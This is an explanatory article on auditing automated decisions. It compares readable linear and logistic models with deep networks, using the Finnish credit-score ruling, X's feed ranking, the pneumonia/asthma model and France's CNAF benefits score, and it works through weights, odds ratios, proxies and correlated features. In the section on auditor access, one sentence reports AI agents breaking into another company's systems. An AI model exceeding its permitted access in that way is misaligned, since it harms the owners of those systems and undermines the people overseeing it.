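# Auditing automated decisions: readable linear models, unreadable deep networks and the alchemy critique

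## What an audit of an automated decision has to find out

An auditor of an automated decision system checks whether the system meets a stated standard, and must be able to report against its operator. The standard may be a law against discrimination, a lender's own policy or a platform's promise to its users. Companies and public agencies use automated systems to grant credit, select benefit claims for inspection, screen job applicants and order the posts in social media feeds. Some of these systems are simple enough for a person to understand from a short list of numbers, but others contain billions of numbers that even their makers cannot read in that way. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for an audit, and it depends partly on what the auditor is trying to find out.

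### A refused loan and a ranked feed

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that the decision required no justification, and then that it was based on a rating from an outside scoring service. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults on record, and the company had not looked at his income. The scoring service had calculated how common bad credit records were in different population groups, and it scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish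 speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018 a national tribunal ruled that the company had discriminated against him. It prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

The scoring method is a *model*, a procedure that turns facts about a case into a number or a decision. Each fact that goes in is a *feature*. In a *linear model* a *weight* multiplies each feature, and the score is the sum of the results:

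score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature (for example, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman) and each w is that feature's weight. If the points in the Finnish system add up, the system is a linear model that would fit on a card. People can choose the weights by hand, but more often they come from *training*, in which a computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known outcomes of past cases, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid.

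The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, involves the same elements on a much larger scale. X (2026) describes the process in the notes to the code it released in May 2026. Software gathers candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, and discards those that are too old or that the user has already seen. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number of candidates at about 1,700 in the 2025 version of the system. The next step is *ranking*, which means scoring the remaining posts and sorting them by score. For each post, a trained model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting the post, or muting its author. A weighted sum turns the fifteen probabilities into one score, with negative weights for muting and reporting. After some adjustments, for instance to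 keep one author from filling the feed, the software sorts the posts and shows those with the highest scores.

An example with invented weights shows the effect. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and ranks higher, although far fewer people would like it. If the weight of a reply is cut to 2, the order reverses.

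The last step of the feed is therefore also a linear model, and its weights have a plain meaning. But the probabilities that go into it come from a *deep network*, a model that passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature, so the network works out what is relevant from a user's past likes, replies and shares. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, commented in January 2026 that any bias towards particular kinds of post is now inside the trained model, whereas earlier versions showed such preferences directly in the code.

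### Four questions

An auditor could ask four different questions about either case, and the evidence that answers one may be useless for another.

The inputs question is *which inputs count, and how much*. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a study by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, puts the main factors in a decision first among the things an explanation can provide, because society often prescribes what must or must not count. For example, a court should consider the child's interests in a custody case, and a prosecutor should not consider race. The Finnish tribunal applied a similar standard. According to a summary by the country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal held that lenders may never use gender as a factor and may consider age mainly for young people, and it found the lender in the case especially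 at fault for using native language. To find a breach of the gender rule, an auditor only has to establish that gender affects the score. For the feed, the inputs question might be how much more a reply counts than a like.

*Why did this person get this result?* This question is narrower than the inputs question, and a good answer to that one may not settle it. Payment defaults presumably weigh heavily in most credit scores, but they don't explain the man's refusal, because he had none. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest two more precise questions, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. In their example, a bank may properly consider income, and even let it decide the matter, but should not rely on it to different degrees for applicants who look alike. On X, an author might ask why followers no longer see their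 posts.

*Do groups fare differently?* Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a simple measure called the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approved 60 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The hard part is often choosing the standard. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it rated as high risk who did not go on to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same rate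 of reoffending in each group. More data on the same defendants would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the tool had to equalise.

*What does the system do to people over time?* The effects question is about consequences that can't be seen in any single decision. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in its news feed. This unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Lending could also have slow effects, because a person whom every lender refuses can't build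 the repayment record needed to persuade the next one. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, distinguish studies that try to identify the parameters driving an algorithm from studies that measure how much the algorithm contributes to a harm, which is roughly the difference between the inputs question and the effects question.

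The inputs question and the individual question seem to need a view inside the model, because both concern how it got from the facts to the result. Bekavac and Mayer argue that studies of a recommender system's outputs can show that it behaves in a certain way, but not why. The group question seems to need only the results and each person's group. To answer the effects question, an auditor has to observe people, because a list of weights doesn't show what happens to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends reading code to learn what a system optimises for, but warns that outcomes are hard to see in code.

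The division has exceptions. An auditor who could submit the Finnish application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, would learn something about an individual case without looking inside the model, but would have to think of testing gender.

### Three meanings of interpretability

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three notions of interpretability.

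*Simulatability* means that a person given the inputs and the weights could do every calculation by hand in a reasonable time and arrive at the same output. A person could do this for a credit points card with four features but not for a linear model with fifty thousand, even though each step is only a multiplication and an addition. This is one reason Lipton doubts that linear models are always easier to understand than deep networks. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, may have too many branches for anyone to hold in mind, even when the path a single case takes through it is short. A person could then simulate one decision without understanding the whole model, which might be enough for the individual question but not for the inputs question.

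*Decomposability* means that each part of the model has a meaning of its own. Lipton's example is a step in a medical decision tree that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, which someone can understand without following the rest of the tree. The inputs must be meaningful too, so a model fails this test if its features are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other data. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for building its scores with *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The features include a person's debt ratio and number of late payments, which a loan officer would recognise. The final weighted sum in X's feed is decomposable, since each weight sets how much one kind of action counts.

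*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the problem that training solves and can prove that the procedure will arrive at a single best set of weights, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found that the training methods for deep networks clearly worked, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. This kind of understanding matters most to an auditor when an operator retrains a model every week, because the version being audited will soon be out of date. A person can have it and still lack the other kinds, for example by knowing exactly how training arrived at fifty thousand weights but being unable to work through them.

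Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can inspect the brain process that produced it. Lipton classes such reasons separately, as explanations after the fact, which may be useful even when they do not describe the mechanism.

### What an auditor may see

How much of this an auditor can understand depends on their access to the system. With *black-box access*, the auditor can choose inputs and see the resulting outputs, but can't see the code or weights. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the code, the weights and the model's intermediate values. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to being able to examine every component as well. Many arrangements fall in between. For instance, an operator might reveal only the probability behind each decision.

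The Finnish applicant had less than black-box access. He knew one input and one output, and he could not resubmit himself as a woman.

Auditors may also get access to documents and staff, which is separate from access to the system itself. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "outside-the-box" access and include training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. They also include source code, while Cen and Alur count it as part of white-box access, so an auditor promised either kind of access should ask whether it covers source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, as well as interviews with staff to check points that the documents leave unclear. Such records can help show what the developers intended, which an auditor cannot establish from inputs and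 outputs or from weights. For example, an auditor who wanted to know in 2017 why Facebook had chosen the number five would have had to ask the people who chose it.

The people with the deepest access are often the least independent. According to the survey by Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams typically have white-box access. Trusted outside auditors typically see only part of a system's internals, regulators may see part or all of them, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access. Auditors invited into a company's offices may still get little access. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main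 model involved. How much access is enough is still disputed, and Goyal and colleagues find that it depends on the task.

### The argument for readable models

One line of reasoning connects these matters and leads to a strong conclusion:

1. To audit a decision, an auditor needs the reasons for it.
2. An auditor can read the reasons for a linear model's decision from its weights.
3. An auditor cannot read such reasons from the weights of a deep network.
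4. The makers of deep networks cannot supply the missing understanding.
5. Therefore nobody can audit decisions made by deep networks.

The first premise comes from ordinary accountability. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that an explanation lets people check whether a decision-maker used a criterion properly, and the Finnish case came to light because the applicant asked for one. The second premise is not strictly necessary for the conclusion, but it gives the argument practical force. If some models do provide reasons, a regulator who insists on reasons is asking for something possible, and a lender who prefers a deep network has chosen it over a model that provides them.

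The usual evidence for the third and fourth premises is testimony from people who build deep networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anyone who looks inside, he explained, finds billions of numbers that somehow carry out the task, and how they do so is not obvious. He gave mortgage assessment as a use from which this opacity excludes such models, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei was writing about systems that generate text, but X adapted the network that ranks its social media feed from one such system, the language model Grok-1. The fourth premise matters because an auditor who cannot read a network might otherwise ask its engineers to explain it, as she could ask an accountant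 to explain a company's accounts. If Amodei is right, asking the engineers would not help in the same way.

As it stands, the argument does not distinguish between the four questions. Its conclusion would rule out both comparing approval rates for men and women and explaining why one man did not get his loan.

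## How a linear model is audited by reading its weights

The argument for readable models assumes that an auditor can find the reasons for a decision in the model's weights. For a small linear model this is largely true, and simple arithmetic shows how. The weighted sum usually also includes a constant b, the *intercept*, from which every case starts:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Logistic regression converts z into a probability p as follows:

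p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. Large positive scores give probabilities close to 1, and large negative scores give probabilities close to 0. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so an auditor can mostly work with the score z directly.

### One refusal, worked through

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from three features and approves every applicant with a z of 0 or more:

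z = 0.5 + 0.04 × income − 0.9 × missed payments − 0.02 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is a percentage. One applicant has an income of 30, two missed payments and a debt ratio of 45. The score is 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.8 − 0.9 = −1.0, which gives a probability of repayment of about 0.27, and the lender refuses.

Each missed payment takes 0.9 off the score z, but few people have a feeling for points of z, so statisticians usually convert the weight into an *odds ratio*. The odds of repayment are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying, and in logistic regression they equal e^z. Each missed payment therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the feature had no effect, and one above 1 that it raised the odds. Readers can easily mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. With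 one missed payment instead of two, the applicant's probability of repaying would be 0.48, so the second missed payment cuts it to 57 per cent of that value, not 41 per cent.

To find the main reason for the refusal, the auditor can compare the applicant with an average one. Suppose the averages are an income of 40, 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 30. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the average gives −0.4 for income, −1.35 for missed payments and −0.3 for the debt ratio. These add up to −2.05, the difference between this applicant's score of −1.0 and the average applicant's score of 1.05. Missed payments account for about two thirds of that difference.

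The reasons for a refusal depend on which applicant the lender chooses for comparison. If it chooses an imaginary applicant whose values are all zero, income counts in this applicant's favour and the debt ratio is the second-biggest reason for refusal. If it chooses the average applicant, the second-biggest reason is low income. An auditor who checks the reasons a lender gives its customers should ask which comparison the lender used.

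The applicant may care more about what would have reversed the decision. The score has to rise by 1.0. An extra 25,000 euros of income would be enough, as would 1.11 fewer missed payments, which in practice means two fewer. Lowering the debt ratio would not be enough by itself, because it would have to fall by 50 points and it is only 45. One fewer missed payment together with 2,500 euros more income would also work. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how many euros one thinks a missed payment is worth, which the model doesn't specify.

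### One list for every applicant

The weights are the same for every applicant. A missed payment takes 0.9 off the score, however rich or indebted the applicant is. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) call a model's full set of parameters "global evidence" because it does not depend on any particular input. In a linear model, a person can also state what each parameter means.

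Reading the weights lets an auditor rule things out for all applicants. If the list has no weight for gender, or a weight of zero, two applicants who differ only in their recorded gender must get the same score. An auditor who submitted pairs of test applications could confirm this only for the pairs she tried. A bank with a single weight on income also cannot rely on income to different degrees for similar applicants, a possibility that worried Doshi-Velez and colleagues.

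The effect on the probability varies from person to person. One more missed payment would lower the average applicant's probability from 0.74 to 0.54, and the refused applicant's from 0.27 to 0.13. The average applicant would still pass and the refused applicant would still fail.

### Recovering the weights from one counterfactual

A lender may want to keep its weights secret but be willing to explain individual decisions. A common way to explain one is with a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes the nearest case that would have got the opposite decision. If the model is linear, one such explanation can reveal almost the whole list of weights.

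The reason is geometric. Treat the three features as coordinates, so that each applicant is a point in space. The points where z = 0 form a flat plane, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. Take any two points u and v on that plane. Since w·u + b = 0 and w·v + b = 0, subtracting one from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0. (The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.) The list of weights, seen as an arrow, is therefore at right angles to every direction within the plane. The shortest route from a point to a plane is also at right angles to it, so it runs along that arrow. If x is the applicant and x′ the nearest point on the plane, then

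x − x′ = λw, where λ = z / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For the refused applicant, the nearest point on the plane has an income of 30.049, 0.892 missed payments and a debt ratio of 44.975. The changes of +0.049, −1.108 and −0.025 are in the same proportions as the weights 0.04, −0.9 and −0.02. A real counterfactual lies slightly beyond the plane in the same direction. The auditor learns how the weights compare with one another, but not their overall size or the intercept. If the model also had a weight for gender, the nearest point would differ in gender too, however slightly.

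Nobody can miss 0.892 of a payment, so this explanation would be useless to the applicant. The method also requires the lender to report the nearest point by straight-line distance, without rounding fractions. Telling the applicant to earn 25,000 euros more would be more practical, but it would reveal nothing about the weight on gender.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use this geometry to work out how many queries an audit needs. In their set-up, the auditor knows what type of model the operator uses but not its weights. She submits cases, and the operator returns a decision and an explanation for each. She must find out whether a chosen feature is *sensitive*, meaning that changing it alone would change the decision in at least some cases.

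Without explanations, an auditor can test whether a feature affects decisions by submitting random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a feature that changes the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs, or about 3,000 if it changes the decision in one pair in a thousand. With a counterfactual from a linear model, she needs one query and cannot be wrong.

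| Model | What the operator returns | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Decision only | On the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear | Decision and nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Decision and anchor | On the order of d log(2C/ε) |
| Decision tree | Decision and path through the tree | On the order of the number of nodes |

Here ε is the share of pairs above which the auditor wants to detect an effect reliably, δ is the risk she accepts of missing it, d is the number of features and C is a constant that depends on d. An *anchor* is a range of values around a case within which the model keeps giving the same decision. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing more from an anchor than from the decision itself, and she has to work out the weights much as she would without explanations.

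Typical cases needed fewer queries than the worst cases. In an experiment on census income data, ordinary anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate the weights to a given accuracy. On credit default data, auditing a decision tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average when the operator returned paths, compared with 905 for random testing.

These results assume that the operator is honest. If the operator answers from a different model, no query can detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking anchors can take more queries than ignoring them and testing random pairs. Finding that a feature is sensitive also doesn't show how much it matters, since a tiny weight on gender would count even if it changed only a handful of decisions.

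### Asthma in the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of someone catching a dangerous error by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, a project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks, which include deep networks, were the most accurate. But a less accurate method produced readable rules, including a strange one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

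Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the resulting prediction of low risk to decide whom to admit would have turned away patients who were at high risk without that care.

The project's logistic regression had also learned this pattern, in the form of a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive. They assumed the neural networks had learned it too. They knew of ways to repair a network for asthma, but had no good way to find what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read.

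Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and used a *generalised additive model*. This replaces each product of weight and feature with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Logistic regression is the special case of a generalized additive model in which every feature's curve is a straight line. The auditor of a generalized additive model reads a graph for each feature instead of a list of numbers. A graph can show, for example, that risk is level up to the age of 50 and then climbs. The fullest version of the model also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, so the effect of one feature in a pair depends on the value of the other.

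Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and a person could see this and delete the term. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the others. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as the greater risk 85.8 per cent of the time, against 84.3 per cent for logistic regression and 84.6 per cent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, however. On another of the 1990s datasets, the neural network had scored 86 per cent and logistic regression only 77.

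Reading the model exposed the asthma problem only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An accuracy test on held-back patients would have missed it. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so a model with the error would predict their survival better than a corrected one. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could only suspect the same cause and recommend further investigation.

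They also had to know how the data had been recorded. Staff had entered normal heart rates as zero, so no patients were recorded between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The graph for heart rate showed little difference in risk across that range, which looked like a medical finding until they checked the data.

### The French benefits score

In France, outsiders have read a linear model that its operator did not want to show them. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, uses a risk score to help choose which households its local offices should check. According to *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the agency at first resisted releasing the code, arguing that fraudsters could use it to prepare files that would escape notice. It then sent the group a copy with almost all the variable names blacked out. After the French commission on access to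 administrative documents intervened, the group obtained two old versions, in use from 2010 to 2018, with only a few names hidden, and published them in November 2023.

A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89, which correspond to odds ratios from about 0.44 to 2.4. The program adds up the coefficients and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. La Quadrature du Net found that, among some forty features, low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum income benefit, and receiving the disability benefit while working all raised the score.

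The group also used the formula to calculate scores for several invented families with two children. The affluent family scored far lower than the families living on minimum income benefits. The group had to guess about thirty facts for each family, and it offers the results only as an indication.

The next version ran until January 2026, and its weights are published in CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*. The table gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for claimants from outside the European Union compared with French ones, so an auditor can tell from that one line that nationality counted. It gives 1.7 for single parents compared with couples with children. Since odds ratios multiply, a single parent from outside the EU had about 2.7 times the odds of a French couple with children whose file was otherwise the same.

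The table's reading note contains the mistake described earlier, because it equates an odds ratio of 1.6 with a probability 1.6 times as high. This is nearly right for a household with a 6.6 per cent risk, which would rise to 10.2 per cent. But a 40 per cent risk would rise to only 52 per cent, or 1.3 times as high. The note is therefore least accurate for households with high scores, which are the ones inspectors check.

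CNAF replaced this version in January 2026 and put the new code online. According to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency chose logistic regression to make the model readable. It trained the model on 12,000 files that inspectors had picked at random and checked. It left out gender, address, nationality and website-use data, and kept other sensitive features only where benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. The part of the model that covers the period before the agency began filling in income declarations automatically has 17 features.

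The weights show which features predict the outcome, but an auditor has to read the documents to learn what that outcome is. Here it is an overpayment of at least 600 euros lasting at least six months, intentional or not. Only 7 per cent of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. La Quadrature du Net argued in 2023 that this choice of target matters more than any single feature. Benefits for poor households have the most complicated rules and therefore produce the most mistakes, so any accurate model of overpayments will flag poor households.

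The group is now using the weights in court. In October 2024 it and fourteen other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined the case and called for the court to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case was still pending on 30 January 2026, when the claimants filed La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), which goes through the new model feature by feature.

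Its figures come from the agency's annex. A partner without work multiplies the odds by 1.3. More than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit multiplies them by 2.6 or 2.7, depending on the period, while an income of twice the minimum wage cuts them by half or more. The claimants learned only from the code that the feature for student children applies to those over 16. The agency's explanatory note doesn't mention the age limit.

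The claimants argue that an odds ratio above 1 on a legally protected characteristic, such as family situation, is direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that calculating a benefit treats nobody worse, whereas selecting people for inspection does. Reading the weights has established which facts count and by how much, but the court still has to decide whether CNAF may use those facts to select people for inspection.

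The claimants needed other evidence for their claim of indirect discrimination, so they obtained an internal CNAF study from October 2025 that compares the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores with all recipients. Single mothers and households with a member from outside the EU are over-represented in the top group, even under the new model, which has no feature for gender or nationality. CNAF disputes the study's reliability, and the claimants reply that it covers every recipient in 2024 rather than a sample. Either way, nobody could have found this pattern by looking for gender or nationality in the list of weights, because other features can carry the same information.

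## When the weights of a linear model mislead

The weights of a linear model describe exactly how it calculates a score, but auditors usually want to conclude more than that. They may infer that a model with no weight for ethnicity ignores it, that the feature with the largest weight matters most, or that a positive weight indicates a real risk. Any of these conclusions can be false even if the auditor reads every weight correctly.

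### Zero weights and proxies

A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another one, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity. If a lender removes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcode, training can give postcode much of the weight that ethnicity would have had.

Suppose a lender trains a linear model to reproduce the scores its staff gave, and the staff took 10 points off every applicant from one ethnic group. Half of the applicants belong to that group, and half live in a certain district. In the district 90 per cent of applicants belong to the group, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. A model trained with both features gives ethnicity a weight of −10 and the district a weight of 0. A model trained without ethnicity gives the district a weight of −8, because applicants there lost 9 points on average and applicants elsewhere lost 1. The average gap between the two groups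 falls only from 10 points to 6.4. The new model also takes 9 points off people from the other group who live in the district, whom the staff had not penalised.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call leaving out suspect features "fairness through unawareness". In their example, a parole model leaves out ethnic origin but uses the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing and in plea bargaining, where some defendants plead guilty to get a lighter sentence. Since most data have a similar history of bias, a developer may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased features. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing up a causal model, which sets out what influences what, and using it to estimate how biased each feature is. But many causal models can fit the same data, so the auditor has to defend the chosen one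 with experiments or expert knowledge.

A simpler check is to try to predict ethnicity from the remaining features. If the prediction is good, the zero weight proves little. The model may still treat the groups alike, because the weights on the proxies might be small or cancel out. To find out, the auditor has to compare the groups' scores, so she needs to know each person's ethnicity, which a lender may not record.

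### Correlated features

Proxies are one result of correlation between features. Correlation also makes the weights themselves unstable, so that two equally good models can have very different lists. For ordinary linear regression, statisticians have an exact formula for this. If every feature is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

variance of the fitted weights = (noise variance / N) × C⁻¹

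N is the number of past cases, and the noise variance is the variation in the outcome that the features don't explain. C is the table of correlations between the features, and C⁻¹ is its matrix inverse. The diagonal entries of the result are the variances of the individual weights, which measure how much each weight would vary if the lender retrained the model on new samples of borrowers.

For two features with correlation r, each diagonal entry of C⁻¹ is 1/(1 − r²). This is 1 for uncorrelated features and about 50 at a correlation of 0.99, so the typical error in each weight is about seven times as large. But the variance of the sum of the two weights is 2/(1 + r) times the noise variance divided by N, and this factor falls from 2 for uncorrelated features to about 1 at a correlation of 0.99. The combined effect of the two features can therefore be estimated well, but the data provide little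 information about how to divide it between them.

Suppose the two features are a borrower's income and the tax she paid. One sample of borrowers might give weights of 0.35 on income and −0.15 on tax, and another −0.05 and 0.26. The sums are almost the same, 0.20 and 0.21. Since few people have a high income and a low tax bill, the two models score nearly everyone alike. But a lender using the first model would tell a refused applicant that her tax payments had counted against her, while a lender using the second would tell her that her income had. Both statements would accurately describe the lender's model, but neither would be a reliable guide to what makes people repay.

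The formula for logistic regression is a little more complicated, but correlated features have the same effect. With more than two features, the factor for each one is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other features can predict. Statisticians call this the *variance inflation factor* and often treat values above 10 as a warning. To calculate it, an auditor needs the training data, or at least the correlations between features, because the weights alone don't determine it.

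Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied the problem mainly on two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 materials and 81 features, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each material conducts electricity without resistance. Eighty of the features summarize eight properties of the material's chemical elements, using ten statistics for each property, such as the mean, geometric mean and range. The second dataset has 40,000 particles in simulated glass-forming liquids, and the task is to predict how far each particle will move. Its 60 features describe six properties of the particle's surroundings, with a separate average of each property for each of ten distances.

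The researchers first trained models on 500 resampled datasets, each with ten times as many cases as features, a ratio they consider realistic for many applications. The models predicted well, but the spread in many weights was at least as large as the average weight. One feature, a weighted average of atomic radius, had one of the largest weights and a variance inflation factor of around 10,000, which means the other features could predict it almost perfectly.

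More data reduced the spread, but neighbouring features still often had weights of opposite sign. With 200 cases per feature, the models were not overfitting, since they explained about 74 per cent of the variation in both the training data and new data. But the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, for example, got weights of opposite sign, even though they carry nearly the same information and correlate in the same direction with the critical temperature.

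A two-feature model shows why. If the features have correlations of R₁ and R₂ with the outcome, the fitted weights are

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose income has a correlation of 0.50 with repayment, tax paid has a correlation of 0.48 with repayment, and their correlation with each other is again 0.99. The weights are then about 1.25 for income and −0.75 for tax paid. Correlations that differ by only 0.02 produce weights that differ by 2, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. This is not sampling error, so data on more borrowers would not change it. An auditor who read the weights would find that paying more tax made a borrower look like a worse risk, although borrowers who pay more tax repay better on average.

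The usual remedy is *ridge regularisation*, which adds a penalty during training for large weights. A number α sets the strength of the penalty. In the income example it works as follows:

| Penalty α | Weight on income | Weight on tax paid | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.246 | −0.754 | 26.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.745 | −0.255 | 25.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.144 | 24.4% |

On the physics data, Sharma and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.1 made the weights much more stable and removed most of the alternating signs. They also proved that with a penalty of α, no variance inflation factor can exceed 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 keeps them all at or below 10. Data on wine quality, household energy use and the popularity of news articles followed the same pattern.

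But ridge regularisation doesn't show which weights are right. As the table shows, changing α can change the signs of the weights while barely affecting accuracy, and developers normally choose α for accuracy. Sharma and colleagues find no fundamental reason to prefer one value when the aim is to interpret the weights. They suggest using fewer, less redundant features instead, but leave open how best to choose them. Their evidence comes from data with far more redundancy than a short credit or benefits score is likely to have, but the weights in such a score can still mislead. The French benefits score, for example, has separate weights for income and for an in-work benefit that depends on income, so it is safer to judge the two together.

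Leaving out a feature can also reverse the sign of another feature's weight. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts who will catch flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those features, the weight on vaccination also reflects their vulnerability.

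### Large weights on uninformative features

A feature can have a large weight even though it has no relation to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with recordings of brain activity. If one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with interference from the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat, the best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second reading from the first. This gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took the size of a weight as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors had detected it. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

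The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with what the person is doing, and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

The same thing can happen with features an auditor would care about. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model has to use a weight on age to compare each patient's reading with what is normal for that age. If normal pressure rises with age, the weight is negative. It stops the model from rating older people as sicker merely because their normal pressure is higher, but an auditor might take it to mean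 that the model rates them as healthier.

An auditor therefore can't conclude that one group gets worse results just because a linear model has a non-zero weight on a protected characteristic. In the 2026 paper's hiring example, such a weight might exploit a real statistical link with job performance, or it might correct another feature for irrelevant differences between groups. In the second case, deleting the weight could make the results less equal. The weight may still be unlawful, since a weight on gender would break the Finnish tribunal's rule whatever its purpose.

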